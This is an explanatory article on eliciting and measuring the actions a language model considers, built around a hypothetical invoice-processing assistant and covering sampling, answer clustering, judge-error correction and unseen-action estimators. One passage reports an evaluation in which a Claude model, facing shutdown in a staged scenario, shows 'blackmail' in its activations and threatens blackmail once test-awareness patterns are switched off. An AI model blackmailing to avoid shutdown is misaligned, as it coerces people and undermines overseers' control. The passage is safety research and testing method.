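# Eliciting and measuring the candidate actions a language model considers

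## What counts as an action a language model considers

A consideration set is the handful of actions a chooser considers before choosing, out of everything the chooser could do. It limits the outcome, because a chooser cannot pick an action that never came up. Consideration sets now matter for language models because companies let these models send email, make payments and edit files. Someone who sees only what a model did cannot tell whether a better action was considered and rejected or never considered at all, and these two faults need different fixes.

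In a hypothetical case, a company pays its suppliers through a bookkeeping assistant built on a language model. The assistant can read purchase orders and invoices, make payments, and write to staff and suppliers. It finds that a supplier agreed to a price of $14,000 but invoiced only $10,000. The assistant pays the $10,000 and moves on to the next invoice. Did it consider telling the supplier about the error?

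A candidate action is something the model could do next in the situation. Here the assistant chose to pay the invoice, but it could also have reported the gap to a manager, paid the full $14,000 or written to the supplier. Different wordings of the same action count as one candidate, such as "I'll let them know about the error" and "Emailing the supplier regarding the undercharge". The target option is the action whose presence or absence the tester wants to establish, in this case "Tell the supplier". The set of all possible actions is much larger and includes, for example, paying the invoice twice. The model's consideration set, if it has one, lies somewhere between the single action it took and the set of all possible actions.

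### Consideration in people

The term "consideration set" comes from marketing. In *Generating options and choosing between them rely on distinct forms of value*, Morris, Phillips and colleagues credit it to Howard and Sheth's 1969 theory of buyer behaviour, which concerned the few brands a shopper seriously weighs. In *Consideration set measurement*, Brown and Wildt (1992) still found no commonly accepted definition of the set, even for people buying groceries and cars.

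Most studies of decisions give participants a menu of options. In *Why we should talk about option generation in decision-making research*, Kalis, Kaiser and Mojzisch (2013) pointed out that someone who has just missed a train, for example, has to come up with the options. They defined an option as a mental representation of a candidate for goal-directed action, and option generation as the forming of such representations. An option need not be possible. A visitor can consider going to see a painting tomorrow, unaware that the museum will be shut. An option also differs from a goal or a plan, because a person can entertain it without intending to carry it out. Considering an option need not be conscious, but it does require a decision. Kalis and colleagues therefore exclude fully habitual behaviour, such as reading a word that happens to be in front of one's eyes, and this exclusion will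 matter for language models.

Morris and colleagues ran nine experiments with 3,972 people in the United States to find out how candidate actions come to mind. They hypothesized that people decide in two steps. In the first, people call up a few candidates by cached value, a stored, rough estimate of how good an action has generally been ("steak is good"). In the second, they deliberate about how good each candidate would be in the present circumstances ("tonight's guest is vegetarian") and pick one.

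In one experiment, how much people liked a dish in general had much influence on whether it came to mind but almost none on whether they chose it. Participants imagined that they had just had dental surgery and had to avoid food that was moist, chewy or full of seeds. They had 30 seconds to choose a dinner, then listed every dish that had come to mind, including those they had rejected at once. Of these dishes, 66% scored above the midpoint of the scale for how much the person liked them in general, and 49% scored above it for how well they suited that evening. Of the dishes people chose, 85% scored above the midpoint for suitability.

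Because food preferences are messy, Morris and colleagues also ran a version in which past value was unrelated to present value. Participants learned to associate the twelve months with points, and then had to name a month whose third letter comes late in the alphabet. Months that had earned many points came to mind more often, even though the points no longer mattered. The effect was small (p-values between 0.01 and 0.05 in three experiments), and the points had no detectable influence on which of the remembered months people picked. In a later experiment, some participants had to name the dinner they would least want and others their favourite. The first group was over six times as likely to report thinking of a dish they liked as the second group was to report thinking of one they disliked.

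A mind has a reason to consider only a few actions. In simulations with 1,000 possible actions, Morris and colleagues found that agents did best by evaluating between 2 and 12 of them whenever past value was an imperfect guide to present value. However, an agent that evaluates so few will sometimes miss the best action in an unusual situation, such as a bookkeeper dealing with a $4,000 undercharge.

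All of this relies on people's memory of what came to mind, which may be incomplete. Morris and colleagues also say that they separate generating options from choosing among them for convenience, and that people presumably go back and forth between the two. Even so, "consider" refers to a process in people, and there is a rough way to ask them about it.

### How a language model arrives at an answer

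A model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Its context is everything supplied to it before it answers, including the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions), earlier turns of the conversation, the task description and the results its tools return. For the bookkeeping assistant, the context is the purchase order, the invoice and whatever the company has written about its duties.

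*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a technical paper on the Claude models, describes the machinery. At each token position the model keeps a long list of numbers, which a stack of layers updates one after another. At the end a fixed matrix turns the list into one score for every token in the model's vocabulary. These scores are logits, and a function called softmax converts them into probabilities for the next token:

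p(i) = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

Here z_i is the logit of token i, the sum runs over the whole vocabulary, and T is the temperature, which the user sets. Suppose two tokens have logits of 2 and 0 and the rest have negligible probability. At temperature 1 their probabilities are 0.88 and 0.12. At temperature 0.5 they are 0.98 and 0.02, and at temperature 2 they are 0.73 and 0.27. Raising the temperature shifts probability from the leading token to less likely ones.

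Software then draws a token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the context and runs the model again, until the answer is complete. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. This product quickly becomes tiny, so researchers usually work with the log-probability, which is the sum of the logarithms of the token probabilities.

At temperature zero, the software always picks the most probable token, which is called greedy decoding. In principle, a tester who uses it will see the same answer every time she repeats the question. If the assistant would pay the invoice in 65% of random samples and report it in 35%, she may well see only payments under greedy decoding.

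Training shapes these probabilities in two phases. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) describes how pretraining makes Claude a pure predictor of the next token and post-training then teaches it to act as an assistant. Post-training makes a model follow instructions and prefer certain answers, so its most probable action is no longer simply the one that would most often come next in ordinary text.

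Many models also write out reasoning, often called chain of thought, before they answer. This reasoning consists of ordinary tokens and becomes part of the context from which the model generates its answer. Whether it includes alternatives depends heavily on the prompt. *NoRA* (2026), a benchmark in which models say what to do next in scenes viewed through a first-person camera, uses several kinds of prompt. Under the direct prompt, the model must choose an action without mentioning other candidates or giving reasons. Under the deliberate prompt, it must compare several plausible actions and then choose one, so the alternatives in its answers are there because the prompt required them.

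### Why "considers" has no single meaning for a model

Nonzero probability is too weak a criterion to be useful for deciding which actions a model considers. Softmax never returns exactly zero, so the consideration set would contain every possible action, including an email telling the supplier about the undercharge and an email to the supplier about something unrelated.

On a strong reading of "consider", the model would have to represent several actions, compare them and choose based on the comparison. Next-token prediction doesn't guarantee that this happens. The assistant may write "Payment" as its first token because that is what usually follows an approved invoice, and the rest of the sentence then follows from that opening. By the standard of Kalis and colleagues, this would be habit, without any option generation. But the model could still compare actions before it writes anything,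 since its layers do a great deal of computation before any token appears.

*Before the Choice* (Sion, 2026) describes an agent that turns left at a junction. The agent may have weighed both paths, repeated a stored response or followed a local rule, and the left turn looks the same in each case. Sion separates three claims combined in the word "considers", each of which needs its own evidence: that the system holds information about an alternative, that it worked out what the alternative would lead to, and that this affected the choice.

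If a language model's samples lean towards ideal values, that does not establish that the model has a separate stage at which candidates wait for evaluation, as in the human account. *Exploring Value Biases* (Sivaprasad, Kaushik and colleagues, 2024) asked GPT-4, a 2023 model, for the average, the ideal and the first number that came to mind for about 40 everyday quantities, such as daily hours of television. In 24 of the 36 categories with usable answers, the spontaneous number fell on the ideal side of the average (p = 0.033), which resembles what psychologists have found in people. However, the individual answers suggest that a tendency to give small numbers would produce much of this pattern. GPT-4's spontaneous number was mostly between 2 and 6 whatever the question, even for calories in a day (3.7), and the ideal for some quantities, such as lies in a week or minutes late for an appointment,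 is below the average. This tendency less easily explains a second experiment, in which GPT-4 was given a hundred graded figures for an invented hobby and, Sivaprasad and colleagues report, its samples again shifted towards the better grades.

### Four measurable stand-ins

A tester can measure any of four narrower stand-ins for consideration and report it under its own name. The tester can check whether the model produces an option when it acts, whether it lists the option when asked for alternatives, whether it gives the option a high score when the tester supplies it, or whether the option appears in the model's written reasoning or in its activations (the numbers inside the network as it runs).

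These three methods can give different answers. The figures below are invented and are based on 200 hypothetical runs of the bookkeeping assistant on the same context, 20 separate requests for a list of things it could do, and one comparison in which the tester supplies four actions and ranks them by the probability the model gives each.

| Candidate action | Runs in which the assistant does it (of 200) | Lists that include it (of 20) | Rank among the four supplied actions | Runs whose written reasoning mentions it (of 200) |
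|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay $10,000 and say nothing | 131 | 3 | 3 | 40 |
| Report the gap to a manager | 69 | 20 | 1 | 118 |
| Tell the supplier | 0 | 17 | 2 | 9 |
| Pay the full $14,000 | 0 | 6 | 4 | 0 |

Someone who looked only at this model's conduct would conclude that it does not consider telling the supplier. The lists would support the opposite conclusion, even though both sets of numbers could be accurate.

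Running the same prompt many times and recording each answer, which is called repeated sampling, gives the firmest evidence of presence. If the assistant wrote to the supplier even once, then that action was available to it in that context. Zero in 200 is much weaker evidence of absence. It is what one would see if the option never came up, and also if it came up every time and always lost. (Choice theory has a theorem to the same effect: choices alone do not fix the set from which they came.)

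Asking a model to list alternatives can overstate what it considers, because the request changes the context and can elicit actions that would never have arisen during the task. *Inverse planning of social interactions in relationships* (2026) uses a language model to generate actions that a person might have taken instead of the one observed, 20 times for each scenario and condition. It describes the result as "observer-constructed" and does not claim that it is the person's own complete set of actions. The same caution applies when a model lists alternatives to its own actions. *The shape of option generation in open-ended decision problems* reports that people's early options resemble one another and have high value, while later ones are more dissimilar and worse. If models are similar, long lists deserve extra suspicion, since a request for ten options probably elicits a few that the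 model would not have considered unasked.

A list can also leave out the action a model takes most often. In the invented results, the assistant pays without saying anything in 131 runs, but only 3 of 20 lists include this. This may be because asking what an assistant could do leads the model to list what it would be proper to recommend.

In scoring, the tester writes the action down and measures how the model responds to it, so the model doesn't have to come up with anything. The tester can measure either the probability the model assigns to the text or the model's verdict when asked to judge it. *Prompts and probabilities in the linguistic assessment of language models* (Pasternak, 2026) compared these two measurements on 282 pairs of sentences that differ only in emphasis. For example, after "Who did Phil give a book to?", "Phil gave a book to the SENATOR" is right and "Phil gave a BOOK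 to the senator" is odd. All seventeen models beat chance when Pasternak measured probabilities. Small models did worse when asked to choose the better sentence, while some of the larger ones did far better.

Pasternak's explanation is that models rarely write emphasis unprompted, which makes the probabilities of any text containing it less reliable, whereas a question puts the emphasis in the input and asks only for a judgment. When he replaced capitals and italics with random strings of symbols, which models would not normally write, the probability measure lost proportionally more accuracy than the forced choice did. He compares the two measures to production and comprehension in people. His sentences were about senators rather than decisions about money, so the parallel is only suggestive, but an action that a model rarely takes unprompted might also score low as text and still be chosen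 when the model compares it with others.

Asking the model what it would do does not solve the problem. *Production and Perception in LLMs* (2026) relies on a 2023 finding by Hu and Levy that models' answers to questions about language diverge from their measured probabilities, and more so as the question moves further from simple next-word prediction. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) reaches the conclusion in its title even though one of its prompts asks the model which of two sentences it, as a language model, is more likely to produce.

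In the remaining nine runs, the assistant's reasoning mentions the supplier, but the assistant then does something else. These may well be the clearest cases of an option that came up but was not chosen, though written reasoning is an imperfect record. *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* (2026) draws on interpretability research, which studies what goes on inside models, and notes that a model sometimes writes a plausible argument for a conclusion it reached by quite different internal computations. It also notes that a model writing poetry activates candidate rhyme words before it writes the line they will end, so alternatives can be present in the model without appearing in its text.

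Anthropic tested its model Claude Sonnet 4.5 in a staged scenario where it works as an email assistant and reads that an executive is having an affair and intends to shut the model down. Sonnet 4.5 never resorts to blackmail, but a technique that reads words off its activations shows "leverage" and "blackmail" while it processes the emails about the affair. A list of candidate actions based on the model's activations would therefore include blackmail, while one based on its conduct would not.

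The word alone would be weak evidence, because a reader can recognise an opportunity for blackmail, or a test about blackmail, without considering it as something to do. "Fake" and "fictional" were also active. A further experiment gives stronger evidence. When Anthropic's researchers switched off the patterns connected with being in a test, the model threatened blackmail in some runs. The action had therefore been available to the model, though the unaltered runs had given no sign of it. A tester could not directly repeat this for the bookkeeping assistant, because the technique in its basic form reads single tokens, and "tell the supplier" is a phrase. She might find "supplier" active in every run, but that would be expected when the model is reading a supplier's invoice.

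## Defining the actions and recognising them in the model's answers

To fill in the invented table of 200 runs, someone would have to read each answer and identify the action it describes. The tester has to decide what to ask the model, which answers count as the same action, and who sorts them. She should decide this before she sees any results, because afterwards it is easy to define a category that happens to include or exclude the target option.

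### The decision prompt

The decision prompt is the text to which the model responds with an action. For the bookkeeping assistant, it should contain the system prompt, documents and tools of its ordinary work, followed by little more than "Process this invoice". It should not ask "Would you pay, report the gap or tell the supplier?", because that gives the model the option the test is checking for. A line such as "be open with our suppliers" hints at that option less strongly. The tester should keep such a line if it is in the company's real system prompt, since it is part of the context she is asking about, but she shouldn't add one herself.

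She also has to decide how many actions an answer may contain. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, collected 750 answers from 15 models to the request "Write a metaphor about time". In 132 of them the model offered a menu of several metaphors, and most of these came from five models. The answers compared time to 37 different things, 26 of which appeared only in menus. A menu from the bookkeeping assistant might read "I could pay this, check with your manager or let the supplier know", which doesn't show which of these it would do. Letting the assistant use its tools mostly solves this problem, because it then has to do something. In a text-only test, the prompt should ask for the single next step, and the tester should count any menus separately.

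### How finely to divide actions

An action category is the set of answers that count as one candidate action, and the result can depend entirely on how wide the category is. If the category is "contact someone about the gap", 69 of the 200 invented runs fall into it, and the option looks common. If it is "tell the supplier", none do, because all 69 messages went to a manager. A category can also be too narrow. "Email the supplier's accounts department before paying" excludes a telephone call or a note sent with the payment, so a model that told the supplier in several ways would seem to do so rarely.

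Answers can be grouped broadly or narrowly, and no single width is uniquely correct. *Calibrated?* (2026), a study of medical question answering, calls the grouping of open-ended answers "inherently underdetermined", since several groupings can be valid at different levels of abstraction. The number of groups can also vary greatly with the clustering method. An earlier paper had reported that models' metaphors for time formed two main clusters, time as a river and time as a weaver. Schaeffer and colleagues obtained 2,150 answers from its authors and ran three clustering methods on them. One found 4 groups, another 5, and the third 42 or 44 depending on a setting.

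These methods find dense regions among embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent each text, but those regions may not correspond to ideas. Schaeffer and colleagues therefore also had a language model label what each answer compared time to. A river appeared in 90.2% of the answers, weaving appeared in 3.3%, and many other comparisons were rarer still. Describing the answers as two clusters leaves out these rare ones, which matter most to a tester looking for one unusual action.

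How broadly an action is defined should therefore depend on the question. In *Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization*, Jain, Lanchantin and colleagues (2025) argue that what counts as a different answer depends on the task. An answer to a maths problem is different if it uses a different strategy, and a response to a request for advice is different if it offers a different view. *NoveltyBench* (Zhang, Diddee and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of how varied models' answers are, counts two answers as different if a user who has seen one would benefit from seeing the other.

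Neither criterion quite suits actions with consequences. In the invoice case, the important differences are who learns of the error and how much money is transferred. A workable definition of the target option is "The assistant sends the supplier a message from which the supplier could learn that it charged less than the agreed price." This includes the question "Your invoice says $10,000 but our order says $14,000, which is right?" but not a suggestion to a manager that somebody should tell the supplier. The tester should record these borderline cases beside the definition.

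The tester can also repeat the count with wider and narrower categories to see whether her conclusion holds. *Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities* (2025), which estimates how much models know beyond what appears in a sample, ran a similar check when testing how varied models' answers are. It tried four clustering thresholds, and its estimated ratio stayed between 20% and 25% for the top six models. The invoice result would fail such a check because it goes from 0 to 69 when the category widens. The tester can still report it if she says which action she counted.

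### Building the reference list

The reference list is the set of action categories that the sorting starts with. The judge uses it, but the model being tested never sees it. If the tester writes the list alone, it will lack any actions she doesn't think of, and if she takes it from the model she is testing, it will probably lack the actions that are missing from the model's answers.

Drawing on several models helps. In *No Single Best Model for Diversity*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked 18 openly available models for as many valid answers as possible and collected 50 answers per question from each. They scored each set by adding up the quality of its distinct answers. No model gave the best set for every question. On a collection of 1,000 open-ended questions from real users, more than five models each had a clear lead on at least 5% of the questions, and on 30% no model had a clear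 lead. The best single model reached 23.8% of the maximum score, while picking the best model for each question reached 33.0%. There was also no overall winner among five closed models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

This is somewhat indirect evidence for pooling, because the score reflects how many good answers a model gives, not whether two models give different ones. When Liu and colleagues took half of the 50 answers from each of the two best models, the score rose on one collection of open-ended questions and fell slightly on another. But a reference list isn't limited to 50 answers, so adding another model's answers takes only the time the tester needs to read them.

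People should contribute to the list too. Eight of the NoveltyBench researchers answered 100 of its prompts themselves, and their answers were more varied than those of most of the models, even though all eight worked or studied at the same institution. Asked for the best car to get in 2023, they named eight different cars. The five GPT-4o answers that Zhang and colleagues print all recommend the Toyota RAV4 Hybrid, which none of the eight people named, so a list drawn from either source alone would have been incomplete. Newer models may vary more than GPT-4o. For the invoice, the tester might ask a few bookkeepers and someone who sends invoices for a living, who is more likely to think of telling the supplier.

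### Sorting the answers

The judge, which may be a person or a model, compares each answer in turn with the definitions of all existing categories. It puts the answer in the category that fits, or creates a new one if none does. Answers it cannot place, perhaps because they break off or describe two actions at once, go into an "other" category, which a person reads. Whenever the judge creates a category, it should recheck the earlier answers, since some may belong there.

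Published procedures are similar but usually compare answers with one another. Zhang and colleagues check each new answer against one randomly chosen member of each group and assign it to the first group that matches. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (McCabe, Melamed and colleagues, 2025) describes a strict test in which two answers count as the same only if each implies the other. "I'll email the supplier about the undercharge" implies "I'll contact the supplier", but not the reverse, so this test would put them in separate groups.

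A model may also be inconsistent when judging whether two answers describe the same action. Suppose the assistant could warn the supplier that its invoice is $4,000 too low, ask whether $10,000 is the right amount, or confirm that $10,000 is on its way. A judge might match the warning with the question, and the question with the confirmation, but not the warning with the confirmation. The groups then depend on the order in which the answers arrive. *Intent Factored Generation* (2025) avoids this by merging all answers connected by a chain of matches. Here, that would group the confirmation with the warning, and if the group were named after the warning, every routine confirmation would count as telling the supplier about the error. Comparing every answer with the same written definition avoids both problems.

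### How accurate judges are

Zhang and colleagues trained a classifier to sort answers automatically, using 1,000 pairs of answers labelled by hand as equivalent or different. Their main text says it agreed with human labels on 79% of 100 further pairs, but an appendix gives 71%. Liu and colleagues used the same classifier and report 88% agreement on 100 pairs from another collection. Because each figure is based on only 100 pairs, chance could move it by six to nine points.

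The classifier's F1 score, which combines the share of its matches that are right with the share of real matches it finds, was lower on the second collection (0.735 against 0.811), so the higher figure doesn't show that it had become better at recognising equivalent answers. When most pairs are plainly different, a judge can achieve high accuracy by labelling them as different. Accuracy is even more misleading for a rare action. If 2 of 200 answers include telling the supplier, a judge that labels every answer "no" is 99% accurate but misses both. The tester therefore needs both the judge's sensitivity, which is the share of real cases it flags, and its false-positive rate, which is the share of other answers it flags by mistake.

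Telling the judge what counts as a difference seems to help. Jain and colleagues gave three models a criterion suited to each type of task, and the models' verdicts on 105 pairs correlated at 0.90 to 0.94 with the majority of human annotators. The NoveltyBench classifier's verdicts correlated at 0.60 overall and at 0.51 on requests for advice or opinions, perhaps the closest type to a decision about an invoice. By contrast, *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) found that GPT-4o and o1-mini, given a general instruction to judge similarity, agreed with people less well than two trained classifiers did.

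The explicit criterion may explain the difference, but the test by Jain and colleagues was probably also easier, because some of its pairs came from models told to vary exactly the features that the judges then looked for. Even the human annotators gave matching labels only about 90% of the time. None of these figures would transfer to invoices, so the tester has to measure her own judge on answers that people have labelled with her categories.

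### Correcting for the judge's errors

Once she knows both error rates, she can correct the count. The judge flags real cases at a rate equal to its sensitivity and all other answers at its false-positive rate, so

observed rate = sensitivity × true rate + false-positive rate × (1 − true rate)

Solving for the true rate, as *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) does, gives a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978:

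true rate = (observed rate − false-positive rate) / (sensitivity − false-positive rate)

Suppose the judge flags 3 of the 200 invented answers as telling the supplier, and has a false-positive rate of 1% and a sensitivity of 90%. The observed rate is 1.5%, and the corrected rate is (0.015 − 0.01) / (0.90 − 0.01) = 0.56%, or about one answer in 200. If the judge flagged only one answer, the formula would give a negative rate, which the tester would report as zero.

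Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, show that an imperfect judge overstates low rates and understates high ones. The judge in this example would overstate the rate of any action that appears in fewer than about 9% of answers. Even if none of 200 answers included telling the supplier, this judge would flag three or more of them about a third of the time.

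The corrected figure also has a wide margin of error, because the tester has to estimate the two error rates as well. Suppose people had labelled 120 answers, and the judge had flagged 1 of the 100 that do not tell the supplier and 18 of the 20 that do. Lee and colleagues' formula then gives a 95% confidence interval from 0 to about 4.5%. More of that uncertainty comes from the false-positive rate than from the 200 answers, so for a rare action most of the labelling should go into answers that do not contain it.

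*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) states that the correction requires the judge's sensitivity to exceed its false-positive rate, and *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the result becomes unstable when the two are close. The judge must also make errors at the same rates on the labelled answers as on the answers under test. Equal error rates are doubtful when the target option is rare, because the 20 positive examples will have to come from people or other models and may be clearer than anything the assistant would write.

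### Reading the answers

The formula only estimates a rate, so the tester reads the three flagged answers to check whether the assistant tells the supplier about the undercharge in any of them. In one, it suggests to a manager that somebody should inform the supplier. In another, it sends the supplier a routine confirmation of the $10,000 payment. In the third, it asks the supplier for a missing invoice number. It doesn't tell the supplier about the undercharge in any of the three, so the count is 0 rather than 0.56% of 200.

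She should read every positive for a rare option, because a single false one could lead her to claim that the option was available when it was not. There will be few positives, so this takes minutes. Lee and colleagues' criterion also favours human reading at the rate and error levels in this example. They compare using a fixed number of human labels to calibrate a judge with using them to estimate the rate directly, and the judge does best when the true rate is near one half.

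Reading only the answers the judge flagged doesn't reveal the cases it missed. With a sensitivity of 90%, it misses one real case in ten, and these would be among the 197 answers it did not flag. The tester should therefore also read a random sample of those, which would reveal whether the judge regularly misses some form of the action, such as a polite question about the price. If the judge missed only one case, though, reading 50 of the 197 gives just a 25% chance of finding it. The tester could read all 200 answers, but if there were thousands, she could use software to extract every message the assistant sent to the supplier's address and read those, whether or not the judge flagged them.

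## Sampling the model repeatedly and estimating what was missed

One clear case of the assistant telling the supplier would show that the option is available. If no such case appears, the tester has to work out how common the option could be and still not have appeared, and how many other options she may have missed. The statistical methods for this come largely from ecology, where researchers use counts of the species they have trapped to estimate how many they have missed. These methods work only if every answer is an independent draw from the same probabilities, which depends on how she collects the answers.

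### Collecting the sample

The tester starts each run in a new conversation. If she asked again in the same one, the assistant would see its first answer and might repeat it or deliberately avoid it. She also turns off any memory that carries over between conversations, and she resets the tools so that each run starts from the same situation, with the invoice still unpaid. She uses the same prompt, model version and settings throughout and keeps every answer, including the failed ones.

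Sampling settings matter because software often discards unlikely tokens before drawing one. Top-k sampling keeps only the k most probable tokens. Top-p (nucleus) sampling keeps the smallest group of top tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. Discarded tokens have zero probability of being drawn. Suppose the assistant has written "I will email the", and the next token is "manager" with probability 0.93 and "supplier" with probability 0.02. Top-p sampling at 0.9 keeps only "manager", so the assistant would never write "supplier" here, however many times the researcher ran it.

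The tester should therefore switch this filtering off where the service allows it, and otherwise state in her report that it was on. *Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities* compared temperatures of 0.7 and 1, each with and without top-p filtering at 0.9, when asking models to name theorems. Temperature 1 without filtering produced the most distinct theorems. If the company runs its own assistant with filtering, the tester also needs a second sample with the company's settings, because an option that appears only without the filter is not available to that assistant.

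She also fixes the number of runs in advance. If she instead stopped as soon as the option appeared and reported a rate of one divided by the number of runs, the estimate would be too high on average. For an option with a true probability of 0.1%, the average reported rate would be about 0.7%, because the option sometimes appears early and produces a very high rate.

### The chance of seeing a rare option

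An option with probability p fails to appear in a single run with probability 1 − p, and in N independent runs with probability (1 − p)^N. The chance of seeing it at least once is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^N

Setting this to 95% and solving for N gives the number of runs a tester needs:

N = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

| Probability of the option in one run | Chance of seeing it in 200 runs | Runs needed for a 95% chance |
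|---|---|---|
| 5% | over 99.9% | 59 |
| 1% | 87% | 299 |
| 0.5% | 63% | 598 |
| 0.1% | 18% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 2% | 29,956 |

Two hundred runs are plenty to observe an option the assistant takes one time in twenty, but they will usually miss one it takes one time in a thousand.

The same formula gives a limit on p when the option never appears. The tester looks for the probability at which 200 misses in a row would happen only 5% of the time, which means solving (1 − p)^N = 0.05. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, and ln(0.05) is almost exactly −3, so the 95% upper bound is

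p ≈ 3 / N

With 200 runs, the 95% upper confidence bound is 3/200, or 1.5% (the exact formula gives 1.49%). For 99% confidence, replacing the 3 with 4.6 gives 2.3%.

The bound means that if the option's probability were 1.5% or more, a sample like hers would turn up at most one time in twenty. It is easily misread as a 95% chance that the probability is below 1.5%. Even a rate of 1.5% would mean that the assistant told the supplier about 15 times in 1,000 runs on this same invoice. The bound applies only to this prompt, not to the rate across the many different invoices the assistant might handle. It also assumes that the judge misses nothing. If the judge caught only nine in ten real cases, the bound would rise to about 1.7%.

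### An invented sample of 200 answers

Suppose the company adds a line to the system prompt telling the assistant to settle discrepancies before it pays. This changes the context, so the counts in the first section no longer apply. The tester runs the assistant 200 times and records its first action in each run. All figures are illustrative.

| First action | Runs (of 200) |
|---|---|
| Ask the manager | 121 |
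| Recheck the purchase order | 58 |
| Hold the payment | 12 |
| Pay as billed | 4 |
| Record a provision (set $4,000 aside in the books in case the supplier claims it) | 2 |
| Pay the full $14,000 | 1 |
| Search the supplier's earlier invoices | 1 |
| Send the invoice to the legal team | 1 |
| Tell the supplier | 0 |

The tester has seen eight kinds of action, three of them only once. Because the assistant never told the supplier in the 200 runs, the bound on that action is 1.5%, whatever else the assistant did. The tester can use the rest of the table to estimate how likely the assistant is to do something it didn't do in any of the runs.

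### Estimating the probability of everything unseen

The missing mass is the total probability of the action categories that have not yet appeared. I. J. Good published a simple estimate of it in 1953, based on an idea of Alan Turing's. The tester divides the number of singletons, which are categories that appeared exactly once, by the number of answers. Here that is 3/200, so the next answer has roughly a 1.5% chance of containing a new category.

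To see why this works, imagine removing one answer and asking whether its action appears among the other 199. It doesn't if the answer is a singleton, and it does in every other case. Doing this for each of the 200 answers in turn produces three "new" actions, so a fresh answer added to 199 others is new about 1.5% of the time. In symbols, if action i has probability p_i, the expected number of singletons divided by n is

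Σ p_i (1 − p_i)^(n−1)

This is exactly the expected missing mass after n − 1 answers. The missing mass after n answers is slightly smaller, so the estimate is a little high. *How Much is Unseen Depends Chiefly on Information About the Seen* (Lee and Böhme, 2024) shows that the expected missing mass depends almost entirely on how many categories appear once, twice, three times and so on in a sample. It depends very little on the total number of categories, which is useful because that number is unknown.

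The bias matters less than the random error. If the number of singletons follows a Poisson distribution, as counts of rare events often do, three singletons are compatible with a missing mass anywhere from about 0.3% to 4.4%. The error falls in proportion to 1/√n, so halving it takes four times as many answers. A better estimator reduces the error only somewhat. Lee and Böhme wrote a program that searches for the best estimator for each sample. When there were at least as many answers as categories, the estimators it found beat Good and Turing's in over 96% of runs, but their mean squared error was still about 80% as large.

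The missing mass and the bound on telling the supplier are both 1.5% by coincidence. The bound limits the probability of one named action, while the missing mass estimates the total probability of all unseen actions. With one singleton instead of three, the estimated missing mass would be 0.5% and the bound would not change. With no singletons, the estimate would be zero, which cannot be literally true of a language model, so the tester should not report it as proof that she has seen every action. The estimate would also be zero if all 200 answers had been to ask the manager, although an option with a probability of 1% would be missing from 13% of samples of 200 answers.

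Rare actions that do appear cause the opposite problem, because they look more common than they are. An action cannot appear in fewer than one of 200 answers, so the lowest rate the tester can observe for anything she has seen is 0.5%. Lee and Böhme give the average observed rate of an action, counting only the samples in which it appears:

p / (1 − (1 − p)^n)

An action with a true probability of 0.1% has an average observed frequency of 0.55% in the samples of 200 where it appears at all, which is more than five times too high. Good and Turing's method corrects for this by estimating the total probability of the actions seen once as 2/n times the number of actions seen twice, where n is the sample size. Recording a provision was the only action seen twice, so the three actions seen once share about 1%, or a third of a percent each. If telling the supplier had appeared in one of the 200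 answers, the tester could have said that the option was available, but "it does this in 0.5% of cases" would probably have been an overestimate.

### Estimating how many actions are missing

A missing mass of 1.5% could be a single unseen action or dozens of very rare ones. Estimating the number is harder than estimating the probability, and the available formulas disagree. The best known comes from the statistician Anne Chao, who published it in 1984. It adds to the actions seen an estimate of those not seen, based on the number seen once (f₁) and the number seen twice (f₂):

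estimated total = number seen + f₁² / (2f₂)

With eight actions seen, three of them once and one of them twice, this gives 8 + 9/2 = 12.5.

Chao's formula follows from the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. The expected number of actions that appear zero times in n answers is Σ(1 − p_i)^n, and similar sums give the expected numbers that appear once and twice. Applying the inequality to these three sums shows that the expected number unseen is at least (n − 1)/n × f₁²/(2f₂), with expected values in place of f₁ and f₂. For 200 answers the first factor is 0.995, so it makes no practical difference. The expected number unseen equals this bound only when all actions have the same probability, and is close to it when the rare actions do. Chao's figure is therefore an estimate of a minimum, and the true number could be far higher.

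A bias-corrected version replaces f₁² with f₁(f₁ − 1) and f₂ with f₂ + 1, because dividing by a small random count tends to inflate the estimate and the original formula divides by zero when no action appears exactly twice. For the invoice, it gives 8 + (3 × 2)/(2 × 2) = 9.5, which lowers the estimated number of unseen actions from 4.5 to 1.5. With 30 actions seen once and 10 seen twice, the two versions would add 45 and about 39.5, a much smaller relative difference. The gap in the invoice example is a sign that the sample contains too few rare actions to support either figure.

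Changing one answer shows the same thing. If one singleton had come up a second time in place of one request to the manager, the original formula would give 9 and the corrected one 8.3. A single answer that the judge puts in the wrong category can distort the estimates as much.

McCabe and colleagues use a third formula, which they apply to samples of about ten answers. They call the number of distinct meanings a model could give in reply to a prompt the "semantic alphabet size", and estimate it as

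number seen × n / (n − f₁)

For the invoice this is 8 × 200/197, or 8.1. The formula assumes that the share of actions seen equals the share of probability seen. The 200 answers cover an estimated 98.5% of the probability, so under this assumption they include 98.5% of the actions. This requires unseen actions to be about as common as the average seen one, but they are unseen largely because they are rare.

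This formula divides by zero if every answer is different, and just returns the number seen if none is a singleton. McCabe and colleagues therefore take the larger of this estimate and a second one, which is based on how strongly the answers in each pair imply each other. They want to measure how uncertain a model is about a factual question, and the combined estimate works well for that. With ten answers, it came closer than a plain count of meanings to a reference value from 100 answers, for all five models and all four sets of questions they tried. But the reference value was entropy, a measure of spread to which rare meanings contribute little, so the experiment doesn't show that the formula counts rare actions correctly.

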